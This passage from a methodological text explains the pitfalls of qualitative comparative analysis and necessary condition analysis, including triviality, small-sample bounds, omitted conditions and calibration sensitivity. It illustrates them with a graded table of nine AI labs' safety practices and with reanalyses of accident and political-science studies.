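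The nine-lab table could mislead in this way. No lab earned a C- for existential safety, so all nine, including the five with a good record, have inadequate plans for controlling very advanced AI. An analyst applying the method mechanically would report inadequate plans as a perfectly consistent necessary condition for a good record. The analyst would not notice the error from the coverage, because 5/9, or 0.56, looks respectable.

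Researchers therefore use another measure, the relevance of necessity (RoN), which Schneider and Wagemann proposed in 2012 as a revision of a formula by Gary Goertz:

RoN = Σ (1 − X) / Σ (1 − min(X, Y))

With yes-or-no scores, the relevance of necessity (RoN) is the number of cases without the condition divided by the number of cases that lack the condition, the outcome or both. Every lab has inadequate plans, so no case lacks this condition and the RoN is 0.

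A condition can also be partly trivial. *Analysis of necessity* looks at 18 countries between the world wars. Democracy survived in eight, all of which had high literacy and were economically developed, so both conditions are perfectly consistent as necessary conditions. But 13 of the 18 countries had high literacy and only ten were developed, so finding high literacy in every surviving democracy is less informative than finding development. The RoN is 5/10, or 0.5, for literacy and 8/10, or 0.8, for development.

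Fuzzy scores can make both a condition and its absence look necessary. In an invented example from the same chapter, most scores are near the middle of the scale. The condition has a consistency of 1.00, and its absence has a consistency of 0.81. A similar problem affects sufficiency when most cases score low on the condition and high on the outcome. A simple check is to calculate the consistency of the practice's absence as well. Only two of the six labs without adequate risk assessment have a good record, so the result for risk assessment is not trivial.

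### What three out of three is worth

That result still rests on three labs. Ragin warns that a perfect record in three cases may be due to chance, and that most social scientists would find a record of 17 out of 20 more convincing, though less consistent. A short calculation shows that a few perfect cases can support only weak conclusions.

Suppose that, in the long run, a share p of all cases with a combination have the outcome. This is the combination's true consistency. If the cases are independent, the chance that k out of k cases have the outcome is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. With p at 0.5, three safe labs in a row would occur one time in eight, which is hardly surprising. With p at 0.37, they would occur about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually treat anything rarer than that as implausible, so they look for the value of p at which

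p^k = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/k)

This value is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true consistency.

| Cases with the combination, all with the outcome | Lower bound on true consistency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 0.76 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Three safe labs are thus compatible with a combination that fails more than 60% of the time. If all nine labs had the combination and a good record, the bound would still be below the conventional 0.75, and the result would be trivial. Showing that a combination fails at most 5% of the time would require 59 labs with no failures, several times as many labs as exist.

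The number of cases can matter more than a few exceptions. Ragin tests two examples against a benchmark proportion of 0.65. Three consistent cases out of three is not significantly better than the benchmark, while 17 out of 20 is. A set of cases with no exceptions would need at least seven cases to pass the same test.

Even these bounds are too generous for AI labs. They assume that cases are independent, but labs imitate and react to each other. They also assume that the researcher chose the combination in advance, because searching through many combinations raises the chance of finding a perfect one by luck.

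Some QCA users would reject the calculation, arguing that the labs are not a sample, since a study that covers every leading lab has no larger population to estimate. Rubinson and Ragin describe QCA as a descriptive technique that does not infer a population's features from a sample. On this view, "all three labs with adequate risk assessment had a good record" is a fact about the Future of Life Institute's grades in mid-2026 and needs no margin of error.

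The objection is correct about that sentence. But people ask which practices are sufficient because they want to know what to do next. A regulator who requires risk assessment expects it to work for models that nobody has built yet. Dul notes that David Hume's definition of a cause covers all similar objects, not just the ones somebody has seen. Once the claim extends to future models, today's labs are a sample of a larger group, and probably an unrepresentative one. A practice that contained the models of 2026 may fail with more capable ones, and the lower bound does not account for that.

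### Testing a necessary condition with few cases

Some claims of necessity can be tested with fewer cases. Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, considered the theory that social revolutions happen only when a state is in crisis. A researcher can test this by collecting cases of revolution and checking whether the state was in crisis each time. The researcher can ignore crises that didn't lead to revolution, because a necessary condition doesn't guarantee the outcome.

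Methodologists had criticised choosing cases by their outcome because it biases regression estimates. Dion agreed that this design cannot test whether crises are sufficient for revolution, because a list of revolutions leaves out the crises that would refute the claim, those that no revolution followed. But Dion held that it is the right design for testing necessity.

Dion then used Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives, to work out how many cases the test requires. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. Either a crisis precedes every revolution, or a crisis precedes each revolution with some lower probability a. After k revolutions that all followed a crisis, the probability that crises are necessary is

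1 / (1 + a^k)

If a is 0.5, this gives 0.67 after one revolution, 0.94 after four and 0.97 after five. Five well-chosen cases would therefore be enough to pass 0.95.

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. If crises are so common that 90% of revolutions would follow one anyway, the formula requires 28 cases (Dion's own table gives 29). When a crisis precedes five out of five revolutions, the lower bound on the true consistency is 0.55, which is just enough to rule out 0.5 but leaves 0.9 possible. Five cases can therefore show that crises precede more than half of revolutions, but not that crises are necessary.

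The same arithmetic applies to sufficiency, except that the relevant cases are those with the condition rather than those with the outcome. Necessity is easier to test mainly because a necessary condition can be a single practice, so every lab with a good record can be used to test it. Sufficiency usually takes several practices, and each added practice leaves fewer labs that have them all. In the nine-lab table, five labs have good records and can be used to test whether risk assessment is necessary. Two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, lack it, so it is not necessary. Only three labs have risk assessment and can be used to test whether it is sufficient.

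Researchers can also apply Dion's reasoning to lists of AI incidents, which contain only failures. If monitoring were sufficient to prevent serious incidents, every serious incident would have occurred at a lab without monitoring. A single serious incident at a lab that closely monitored its models would refute the claim. A list in which no affected lab had monitoring would support it, but only if monitoring were common among labs. If few labs monitor their models, most incidents will happen at labs without monitoring, whether or not monitoring works.

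A failure that occurs when a condition is met does not show that the condition is unnecessary. Dion discusses Richard Lebow's study of 13 international crises in which deterrence failed. In eight of them, the defending side had met four conditions that Lebow called necessary for deterrence to succeed. Lebow took this as evidence against deterrence theory, but it shows only that the four conditions are not sufficient. In the other five crises, the conditions were missing and deterrence failed, as the theory predicts. Similarly, an incident at a lab with external testing does not show that labs can do without external testing.

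How a researcher finds cases can also determine the result. Dion warns against using the condition to find cases of the outcome, for example by looking for revolutions in books about state crises. Using METR's list of twelve companies would create this problem. The list includes only companies that have published a safety policy, so a published policy would appear necessary for every outcome.

Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, disputes the idea that some cases are irrelevant and argues that every case in a carefully defined population provides evidence. Any case could have the outcome without the condition, so each one that does not is some evidence that the condition is necessary. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002) replied in *Watching Your Posterior*, since Seawright had criticized their procedure as well as Dion's.

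The dispute resembles a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe, which fits the second statement, seems to support the first. A common Bayesian answer is that it does, but only very slightly, because the world contains so many things that are not black. The puzzle matters much less with nine labs, because there are few irrelevant cases and a researcher can examine every lab.

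### Necessary levels of a practice

QCA treats a practice as either necessary for an outcome or not. Jan Dul, a management researcher, developed necessary condition analysis (NCA) to find what level of a condition is necessary for a given level of an outcome. In *Comparing NCA and QCA*, Dul (2020) presents NCA as a complement to QCA and regression.

NCA plots each case with the condition on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. If the condition is necessary, the upper left corner stays empty, because no case reaches a high outcome with a low level of the condition. A line called the ceiling separates the empty area from the cases. In the nine-lab table, information sharing and current harms produce this pattern:

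| Current-harms grade | Lowest information-sharing grade among labs that reached it | Labs that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| C- or better | D | 5 |
| C or better | B- | 3 |
| B- or better | B+ | 1 |

With standard grade points (0.7 for a D-, 1.0 for a D and so on), the empty corner fills about 39% of the area between the lowest and highest scores on both axes. This share, 0.39, is the effect size in NCA, and a permutation test checks whether chance could have produced it.

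NCA does not require calibration, which is a practical advantage when studying labs. It works with any meaningful and reliable scores, so a researcher could use the grades as they are without deciding where "adequate" begins. A QCA with a cut-off of C- would have missed the pattern, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score below that on information sharing and still have good records. NCA also has its own test for triviality. According to *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, a condition can count as trivial if most cases exceed the level that the highest outcome requires. No lab exceeds Anthropic's B+ here, so information sharing is not trivial by this test.

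Dul allows for rare exceptions, but not for a condition being "probably" necessary. If a lab had poor information sharing and an excellent record, the researcher would first check the data for errors. A genuine case could stand as an exception worth studying, but several would be a reason to reject the claim of necessity. NCA also assumes that the condition comes before the outcome, but the institute's grades do not establish that order.

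Fewer labs provide evidence for the more demanding levels. All five labs with at least a C- for current harms had at least a D for information sharing, which gives a lower bound of 0.55. The evidence that a C for current harms requires a B- for information sharing comes from three labs, which gives a bound of 0.37. The evidence that a B- requires a B+ comes only from Anthropic, which gives a bound of 0.05.

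## Several routes to the same outcome

In the nine-lab table, three of the five labs with good records have adequate risk assessment, but the other two, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, lack it. If the grades are right, there is more than one sufficient route to a good record, which QCA users call equifinality.

In an invented example, a lab stays safe if outsiders test its models strictly (T) and an internal body has the power to halt a release (P). A lab also stays safe if it releases its models only to a few vetted customers (N) and keeps them strongly contained (C):

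T·P + N·C → safe

The plus sign expresses equifinality, and the dots mean that conditions work only together. A solution can have either feature without the other. T·P → safe has one route that requires both practices, while T + N → safe has two routes of one practice each. Equifinality also differs from model ambiguity. Under equifinality, the routes belong to one solution and each leads to the outcome, whereas under model ambiguity, rival solutions fit the same data and the researcher cannot tell which is correct.

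Testing in this example is what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition in 1965. It is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a combination that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the outcome. Testing and a power to halt are enough together to keep a lab safe, but neither is enough alone. A lab can also be safe without either if it has narrow release and containment. Mackie's own example was a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit starts a fire only if something flammable is nearby, and houses also burn down for other reasons.

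An INUS condition can matter a great deal and still show no correlation with the outcome. In an invented example of eight labs, two have testing and a power to halt, and both are safe. Two have only testing, and both have incidents. Two have narrow release and containment, and both are safe. The last two have none of the four practices, and both have incidents. Half the labs with testing are safe, and so are half the labs without it, so the correlation is zero. Yet the two labs that combine testing with a power to halt would be unsafe without the testing. A rule that required only testing would help none of the eight labs, because the two with no practices would still have incidents, as the labs with only testing do.

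### Weak models as a route to safety

The easiest way for a lab to have a clean record is to build models that cannot do much harm. If K stands for highly capable models, a QCA might produce

T·P + ~K → safe

Weak models could be a correct description of how some labs reached safe outcomes, but they would be bad advice. Most labs with weak models lack the money, chips or skill to build better ones, and would build them if they could. As their models improve, they lose this route to safety and have no safeguards to fall back on. A lab that could build or release a stronger model but decides not to has made a choice that others could copy, so a researcher should treat that choice as a separate condition.

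A lab can also have a clean record because it is little known. Public incident databases depend heavily on outside reporters. Of the 962 incidents that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses, only 48 have a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer.

Leaving capability out of the analysis can make an unrelated practice look effective. In a small lab, the chief executive can personally sign off every release. Suppose four small invented labs do this, all with weak models, and none has a serious incident. Four large labs with strong models don't do it, and all of them have incidents. In a table with sign-off as the only condition, sign-off is perfectly consistent as both a sufficient and a necessary condition for safety. Adding capability gives this table:

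| Chief executive signs off | Highly capable models | Invented labs | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | 0 | Unknown |
| No | Yes | 4 | No |

Having weak models now explains the results exactly as well as having sign-off does. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a lab with strong models and sign-off or a lab with weak models and no sign-off, and neither exists.

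Every lab with sign-off was safe and no lab without it was, so the smaller table has no contradiction to show the researcher that a condition is missing. A missing condition produces a contradiction only if it varies among the cases in a row.

*Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression* (Seawright 2005) argues that QCA makes more demanding assumptions than its users admit. Regression assumes that any cause left out of the model is unrelated to the causes included. The original, crisp-set form of QCA assumes that no relevant cause is missing, because it treats all cases with the same combination of measured causes as causally identical. If safety requires T, P and some unmeasured factor Z, then reporting that T and P together are enough for safety amounts to claiming that Z is irrelevant. Seawright notes that, taken literally, the assumption would require researchers to measure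 even the weather and traffic whenever these might have affected an outcome.

QCA users can reply that knowing their cases helps them notice what is missing. Seawright answers that regression users can know their cases too, and that nobody can include a cause that nobody has thought of. The QCA users' reply works better for capability than for causes in general, since anyone who knows the industry would think of capability. But omitting capability also violates the weaker assumption that regression makes, because labs with stronger models tend to be larger and to have more formal safety practices, so capability is related to the conditions under study. Radaelli and Wagemann (2018), in *What did I leave out?*, compare how users of the two methods detect and repair such omissions, and argue that researchers must settle questions about causality before they turn to technical fixes.

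Adding capability as a condition doubles the nine-lab table for the four practices from 16 rows to 32, with only the same nine labs to fill them. A single yes-or-no condition for capability is also crude, because a model can be too weak to help with a biological weapon and still be able to produce abusive images.

The other remedy is to study only capable labs, but this leaves fewer cases. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine labs in the table mainly for capability, yet they still differ in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three with adequate risk assessment, are also widely seen as leaders in capability. If a researcher counted only these three as highly capable, the capability column would be identical to the risk assessment column. Building the most capable models would then appear sufficient for a good record.

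### A separate explanation for every lab

Equifinality, where different routes lead to the same outcome, is common in social life, and QCA's ability to find it is one of the main reasons to use the method. With few cases, however, QCA finds it too easily. There are 510 ways to divide nine labs into some that are safe and some that are not. If a researcher's conditions put each lab in its own row of the truth table, QCA would return perfectly consistent routes for all 510.

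Seawright shows that the number of routes an analysis finds can depend on how the data are scored. One analysis used eight conditions, including recession, poverty and union strength, to explain the success of left-wing parties in Latin American elections, and found two routes. When the vote shares were scored differently, it found eleven routes for the same elections. Seawright thought that having so many would push researchers towards highly idiosyncratic explanations of individual cases.

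The nine-lab table invites the same response. With a cut-off of C-, five labs have none of the four practices, and of these only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have a good record. A researcher will want to know what distinguishes them from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. One candidate is how often their models refuse harmful requests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score above 0.80 on AIR-Bench, which measures this, and the other three score below it. Meta has no score, so this illustration leaves it out:

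| Adequate risk assessment | AIR-Bench of 0.80 or more | Labs | Good record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| Yes | No | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| No | Yes | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Yes |
| No | No | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | No |

The table has no empty rows and no contradictions, and it reduces to two routes:

adequate risk assessment + frequent refusal → good record

Each route has a consistency of 1.00, and together they cover all five labs with good records. This looks like a clear example of equifinality.

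Unique coverage is a check on how much each route contributes. It is the share of the outcome that one route covers and no other route does. A researcher can calculate it by removing the route and seeing how far the coverage of the whole solution falls:

unique coverage of a route = coverage of all routes − coverage of the other routes

Risk assessment again has a coverage of 0.60. Frequent refusal covers four of the five labs with good records, or 0.80. Together the two routes cover all five, and Anthropic and OpenAI fit both. A route's unique coverage is the share of the five labs that fit only that route. It is 0.20 for risk assessment (Google DeepMind) and 0.40 for frequent refusal (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud).

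The apparent need for a separate risk-assessment route therefore depends on one lab, Google DeepMind, which scored 0.77 on AIR-Bench. If it had scored 0.80, it would fit both routes. The unique coverage of risk assessment would then be zero, because frequent refusal alone would account for every good record.

A route has a unique coverage of zero when every case it describes also fits another route. In Rubinson and Ragin's study of women who had crossed the Mexican border, the simplest version of the solution had seven routes. Three of them had a unique coverage of zero, which they took as a sign of redundancy.

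A positive unique coverage is harder to interpret. Another route in the same study strongly described just two women. Both needed work, had close ties to the United States and planned to cross again although bandits had accosted them. Rubinson and Ragin suggest that the women's experience and short last journey outweighed the danger. They may be right, but almost any two people have enough in common to support a plausible explanation. The route's unique coverage of 0.07 means that no other route accounts for these women, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

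Unique coverage doesn't show whether a route makes sense, either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also the only two labs whose safety frameworks received exactly a D-. If "a framework grade of exactly D-" replaces frequent refusal as a condition, the solution still has perfect consistency and covers all five good records, and the new route has the same unique coverage as frequent refusal, 0.40. It is implausible that a D- framework protects a lab when neither a D nor an F does, but consistency and coverage scores can't rule it out.

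Frequent refusal is a more sensible explanation, but the cut-off of 0.80 was chosen to separate the labs. The institute's reviewers also saw the AIR-Bench scores before they graded current harms, so the route may partly reflect how they reached their grades.

When a lab fits two routes, unique coverage cannot show which of them kept it safe. Two overlapping routes can each have a unique coverage near zero even if only one of them is responsible for the safe outcomes. Researchers have to examine the lab itself, for instance by checking whether its risk assessments ever changed a release.

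### Routes to worse accidents

Safety researchers in other fields have used QCA to find the different ways accidents happen. *Laadullinen vertaileva analyysi terveydenhuollon vaaratapahtumiin myötävaikuttavista tekijöistä* (Lehesvuo and Nordin, 2026), a Finnish study of patient safety, examined 20 serious incident reports from one hospital. Patients came to harm in 11 incidents, and the other nine were near misses. The conditions were five contributing factors: poor communication among staff, poor communication with the patient, active errors such as a wrong dose or a late diagnosis, shortages of staff or time, and inadequate procedures.

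They found three routes to harm, each of which includes an active error and an absence of communication problems among staff:

| What else the route requires | Harm incidents covered | Covered by this route alone |
|---|---|---|
| No problem with procedures | 5 of 11 | 3 |
| Shortages, but good communication with the patient | 3 of 11 | 2 |
| Poor communication with the patient, but no shortages | 2 of 11 | 1 |

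The unique coverages in the last column, derived from the study's published case table, are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. The third route depends on a single incident that the others do not cover. The routes to a near miss have just as little support, with one or two incidents each.

Lehesvuo and Nordin call active errors an INUS condition because no patient was harmed without an active error. But that is the test for a necessary condition. An INUS condition has to be essential to only one route to the outcome, whereas active errors were present in all 11 harm incidents. Every harm incident also had an investigation or a preliminary inquiry, while eight of the nine near misses had only the original report, so investigators may have found more errors in the harm incidents because they examined those more closely.

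The three routes cover only eight of the 11 harm incidents. The other three had the same combinations of conditions as near misses, so they belong to no route. They are also the only harm incidents in which staff communicated poorly with each other. Lehesvuo and Nordin note that every route to harm requires an absence of communication problems among staff, and suggest that recent investment in communication may be one reason. The simpler reason is that the routes leave out every harm incident that had such problems. With 20 cases and 32 possible combinations, two combinations with mixed outcomes were enough to change what the study appeared to show about teamwork.

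In *Generation paths of major production safety accidents*, Zhou, Zhang and Fu (2023) compared 18 major industrial accidents in China with 19 lesser ones. They found five routes to a major accident, which together covered 68% of the major cases. One route combined rule-breaking or operator error with a failure to meet technical requirements and weak safety management. They also concluded that weak external supervision was a necessary condition for a major accident, with a consistency of 0.905.

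Some of the published figures cannot be right. One route has a coverage of 0.222 and a unique coverage of 0.372, but a route cannot cover more cases alone than it covers in total. At least one of the consistency figures for supervision is also wrong. The paper gives 0.498 for strong supervision and 0.905 for weak supervision, but the two must add up to 1 because the study scores each accident as either major or not.

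*A systemic approach to accident prevention* (Liu, Zhang and Feng, 2025) is the largest of the three studies, covering 80 accidents, 16 from each of five Chinese industries. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which companies and regulators issue instructions and rules and need accurate information back about what is happening. The four conditions count errors in the controls, errors in feedback, failures inside the controlling organisations, and errors in the process under control. The study combines QCA with necessary condition analysis.

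The routes differed by industry. In chemical accidents, feedback errors were central to both routes to a high death toll. In construction, the single route to many deaths combined control errors, feedback errors and organisational failures. In coal mining, deaths followed organisational failures together with errors in the process itself. These differences are a reason to study industries separately, but that leaves only 16 accidents per industry for 16 possible combinations. One of the four routes to high economic losses in coal mining has a unique coverage of zero, meaning it adds nothing to what the other three explain.

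Like METR's list of agent incidents, all three studies include only cases in which something had already gone wrong. Their "good" outcomes are near misses and less severe accidents. In coal mining, Liu and colleagues set the crossover between lower and high death tolls at 15, so an accident that killed a dozen miners falls on the lower side. They describe some routes to lower severity as ways of avoiding fatalities, but an accident with three deaths would count towards those routes. The three studies can therefore show what makes an accident worse once it happens, but not which combinations of practices are enough for safety.

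A list of accidents can even make a useful practice look harmful. Suppose a group of labs would have 100 minor incidents and 10 severe ones without monitoring, and monitoring prevents 95 of the minor incidents and 5 of the severe ones. Five of each remain, so half the incidents with monitoring are severe, compared with about 9% without it. A QCA of incidents could then identify monitoring as part of a route to severe harm, even though it halved the number of severe incidents.

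Zhou and colleagues defend studying only accidents by arguing that researchers cannot measure accidents that did not happen. They face this difficulty because each case in their study is an accident. A study that treats each lab or model release as a case can include those that had no accident, as could a study of factories or hospital wards.

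## Deciding which labs count as having a practice

Most of the results so far from the nine-lab table use C- as the passing grade. At that cut-off, Meta counts as having an adequate safety framework and Z.ai counts as having a good record. If the passing grade were a C, neither lab would qualify. QCA requires a cut-off for every condition and for the outcome, and choosing these cut-offs is the main task of calibration.

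In *Fuzzy Sets*, Ragin compares calibration to the marks on a thermometer. A reading of 20 degrees Celsius is informative because water freezes at 0 and boils at 100. Without fixed points, we could tell that one object was warmer than another but not whether either was hot. Similarly, knowing that Meta's framework earned a higher grade than xAI's doesn't settle whether Meta's is good enough for Meta to count as having the practice.

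### From a grade to a degree of membership

Ragin's direct method converts numbers into fuzzy scores. The researcher names the set and chooses three anchors: a value at which a case is fully out of the set, a crossover point, and a value at which it is fully in. For the set of developed countries, Ragin used national incomes of $2,500, $5,000 and $20,000 per person.

The method places each case on a log-odds scale, which runs from −3 at the lower anchor through 0 at the crossover to +3 at the upper anchor. If x is the case's raw value, its position d is

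d = 3 × (x − crossover) / (upper anchor − crossover), for values above the crossover

d = 3 × (x − crossover) / (crossover − lower anchor), for values below it

A standard formula then converts d into a score between 0 and 1:

membership = e^d / (1 + e^d)

This gives 0.05 at the lower anchor, 0.5 at the crossover and 0.95 at the upper anchor. The curve is steepest around the crossover, so small differences between cases matter most there.

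A membership score measures the degree to which a case belongs to a set, not the probability that it does. In Ragin's example, the statement "beer is a deadly poison" might have a truth value of 0.05, because beer is very slightly poisonous. Millions of people drink beer, but few would if it had a 5% chance of killing them.

Meta's safety framework received a C-, which is worth 1.7 points. Suppose a researcher treats 0 points (an F) as fully out of the set of labs with adequate frameworks, 3 points (a B) as fully in, and 1.5 points as the crossover. Then d, the log odds of membership, is 3 × 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.4, and Meta's membership is 0.60. If the researcher raises the crossover by half a point, to 2, d becomes 3 × (−0.3) / 2 = −0.45. Meta's membership falls to 0.39, and Meta no longer counts as having an adequate framework because its membership is below 0.5.

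| Lab | Framework grade | Crossover at 1.5 | Crossover at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Meta | C- (1.7) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| xAI | D (1.0) | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.7) | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F (0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The higher crossover also gives Google DeepMind a score of exactly 0.5, so it belongs to no row of the truth table and the analysis ignores it. Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, likens this to throwing away data and advises researchers to choose a crossover that doesn't equal any case's raw score. But a crossover of 1.9 would put Google DeepMind in the set and 2.1 would put it out, so the researcher still has to decide whether a C is enough to count as having the practice.

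The right anchors depend on what the set is meant to contain. Turkey, with an income of $2,980 per person, had a membership score of 0.08 in Ragin's set of developed countries. When Ragin redefined the set as "at least moderately developed" countries and lowered the anchors to match, Turkey's score rose to 0.57. A set of labs with *some* safety framework would need lower anchors than a set with an *adequate* one.

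Letter grades are also a poor fit for this formula. Rutten would use it only for ratio scales, such as income, where the distances between values are meaningful. Moving from F to D- adds 0.7 points and moving from D- to D adds 0.3, but nobody has shown that the first move takes more than twice as much improvement as the second. For data like these, Rutten recommends a few levels described in words, such as "moderately" or "mostly" adequate, each with its own definition.

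The letter grades are also imprecise. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a C+ for an overall score of 2.66, which is 0.04 short of a B-, so it evidently rounds down. It probably rounds the domain grades down too, because every lab's overall score is higher than the average of its six domain grades. A lab listed one grade below a cut-off may therefore have missed it by a hundredth of a point.

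### The nine labs at three cut-offs

Crisp sets avoid the formula but still need a cut-off. Applying three neighbouring cut-offs to the nine-lab table, with the same grade required for each practice and for a good record, gives:

| Grade required | Labs with all four practices | Labs with a good record | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D+ | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | 0.75 | 0.60 |
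| C- | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The same five | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With a cutoff of D+, the combination of all four practices only just reaches the conventional minimum of 0.75 and misses the stricter 0.80 that many researchers use, because Meta has all four practices and a bad record. With a cutoff of C-, Meta no longer counts as having all four, so the combination looks sufficient. It isn't necessary, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have good records without any of the four.

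At C, Google DeepMind no longer has adequate governance but still has a good record. Governance therefore drops out, which leaves

risk assessment · safety frameworks · information sharing → good record

This combination has a consistency and a coverage of 1.00. All three labs that have it have good records, and no other lab has a good record, so it appears both sufficient and necessary. The same grades have now led to three different conclusions: the four practices are not reliably sufficient, they are sufficient but not necessary, and three of them are both sufficient and necessary.

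Raising the cutoff from C to C+ leaves only Anthropic with a good record. Anthropic is also the only lab with adequate governance, so governance, which made no difference at C, now matches the outcome perfectly.

A researcher can require different grades for different practices, since a C for governance and a C for information sharing describe different things. Choosing D+, C- or C as the cut-off separately for each of the four practices and the outcome gives 3^5 = 243 settings. In 237 of them, every lab with all four practices has a good record. The six exceptions are the settings in which Meta has all four. Coverage, however, ranges from 0.40 to 1.00. The claim that the four practices are sufficient is therefore much less sensitive to the cut-offs than the claim that they are necessary. But it holds in so many settings because the same three labs lead in every practice, and at most those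 three labs support it in any setting.

### What fuzzy scores change

Fuzzy scores record whether a lab barely passes or passes easily, but they don't solve this problem because minimisation ignores that information, as Rutten (2025) argues in *Making degreeness count in QCA*. A lab with a score of 0.51 goes into the same row of the truth table as a lab with 0.99, but a different row from a lab with 0.49.

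Consistency for safety frameworks rises from 0.75 with a cut-off of C- to 0.80 when both the practice and the record have fuzzy scores, using anchors of 0, 1.5 and 3. This is mainly because Meta, the one clear exception, has a membership score of only 0.60 in the set of labs with adequate frameworks, so its bad record counts for less.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also raise consistency, even though they are mostly outside the set of labs with adequate frameworks. The formula counts them as support because their framework scores are lower than their scores for a good record. Without them, consistency would be 0.78. Rutten objects to this feature of fuzzy consistency because labs that lack adequate frameworks provide no evidence about whether adequate frameworks are enough.

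Either fuzzy or crisp sets can be the stricter test, although some methodologists have recommended fuzzy sets as the stricter one. In Rohlfing's comparison of 267 truth-table rows, consistency was higher with fuzzy scores in 167 rows and with crisp scores in 82. But among the rows that reached 0.75 with both types, the crisp score was higher in 76 and the fuzzy score in only eight. Which type is stricter depends on where the cases lie, so a researcher cannot know in advance.

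Researchers can therefore pick the more convenient type, and readers often cannot tell why they chose it. Of 26 QCA articles from 2016 that Rohlfing reviewed, 17 did not discuss the choice. Rohlfing accepts that a researcher who finds nothing with one type may try the other, as long as they report both results and present the study as exploratory.

### Three published studies with slightly different settings

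Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, tested how much such choices matter by reanalysing three political science studies that used fuzzy sets. They varied the calibration, the consistency a row needs to count as sufficient, and the number of cases it needs to be included in the analysis. None of the three articles had reported every setting needed to repeat its analysis exactly.

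In a 2012 study, Ahn and Lee examined why South Korea's welfare spending was high in some years and not in others. Krogslund and colleagues focused on a model with three conditions: a large elderly population, unemployment and income per person. Across all the settings they tried, the model produced nine different solutions. When they kept the original consistency threshold of 0.85 and changed only the number of cases required per row, they got three different sufficient combinations. Moving the crossovers by up to 2.5% more than doubled the number of possible solutions.

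Samford's 2010 study used seven conditions to explain rapid trade liberalisation under 61 Latin American governments. It produced 52 different solutions. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the main result. Calibration mattered less here, since moving the crossovers by up to 5% had little effect as long as the threshold was above 0.50.

Koenig-Archibugi (2004) examined why some of the European Union's 15 members wanted a common foreign and security policy. When a single country was enough to fill a row, the solution changed with about every 0.06-point shift in the consistency threshold, even near the top of the scale. The study had no crossover point to move, so Krogslund and colleagues altered all the fuzzy scores instead. The results were stable with errors of up to 1%, began to change at 2.5% and changed extensively at 5%.

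They then added a meaningless condition to each study by giving every case a random score between 0 and 1. A good method should usually discard it. Instead, the random condition became part of a sufficient combination in 75.2% of the runs for Ahn and Lee, 99% for Samford and 100% for Koenig-Archibugi.

The nine-lab table shows how this can happen. Suppose each lab tosses a coin, and the researcher adds the result as a fifth condition to the analysis that uses a cut-off of C. Minimisation removes the coin from a combination only if that combination occurs with a good record both among labs that tossed heads and among labs that tossed tails. Google DeepMind is the only lab with adequate risk assessment, frameworks and information sharing but without adequate governance. No other lab has this combination, so the coin always stays in the solution unless the researcher makes assumptions about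 combinations that no lab has.

The other settings also affect the nine-lab results. If the cut-off is D+, raising the consistency threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 leaves no sufficient combination. If the cut-off is C, requiring at least two labs per row removes Google DeepMind's row, which puts governance back in the solution.

Some of the instability that Krogslund and colleagues found has little practical importance. In both their main analysis and their random-variable test, they drew consistency thresholds from the whole range between 0 and 1, so their totals of nine and 52 solutions include some from settings that no careful researcher would use. Ahn and Lee also set their crossovers so that half the years fell on each side, which is the kind of arbitrary line that Rutten warns against. But the change from 0.75 to 0.77 is well within normal practice.

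Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa (2016) add in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that this test and earlier ones counted any two different solutions as a disagreement, even when one only adds detail to the other. For example, "an elderly population and high income" is compatible with "an elderly population, high income and low unemployment". By this standard, the nine-lab solutions for C- and C are compatible, since they differ only in that the solution for C omits governance. They would still have different implications for a regulator deciding whether to require better governance.

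They also point out that a change in settings can affect the solution only if it changes the truth table. This makes letter grades more stable in one respect. No lab scores between 1.3 and 1.7, so moving a crossover of 1.5 by 5% changes nothing. A crossover of 2 has no such margin, because several labs score exactly 2.

An earlier paper, *Assessing the Robustness of Crisp-set and Fuzzy-set QCA Results* (Skaaning 2011), varied the calibration, the number of cases per row and the consistency threshold on a textbook dataset. According to Krogslund and colleagues, Skaaning found that the results were not especially sensitive in practice. They object that Skaaning tried only a few widely spaced settings, and so could not have detected the effect of very small changes.

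### Is there an outside standard for safety practices?

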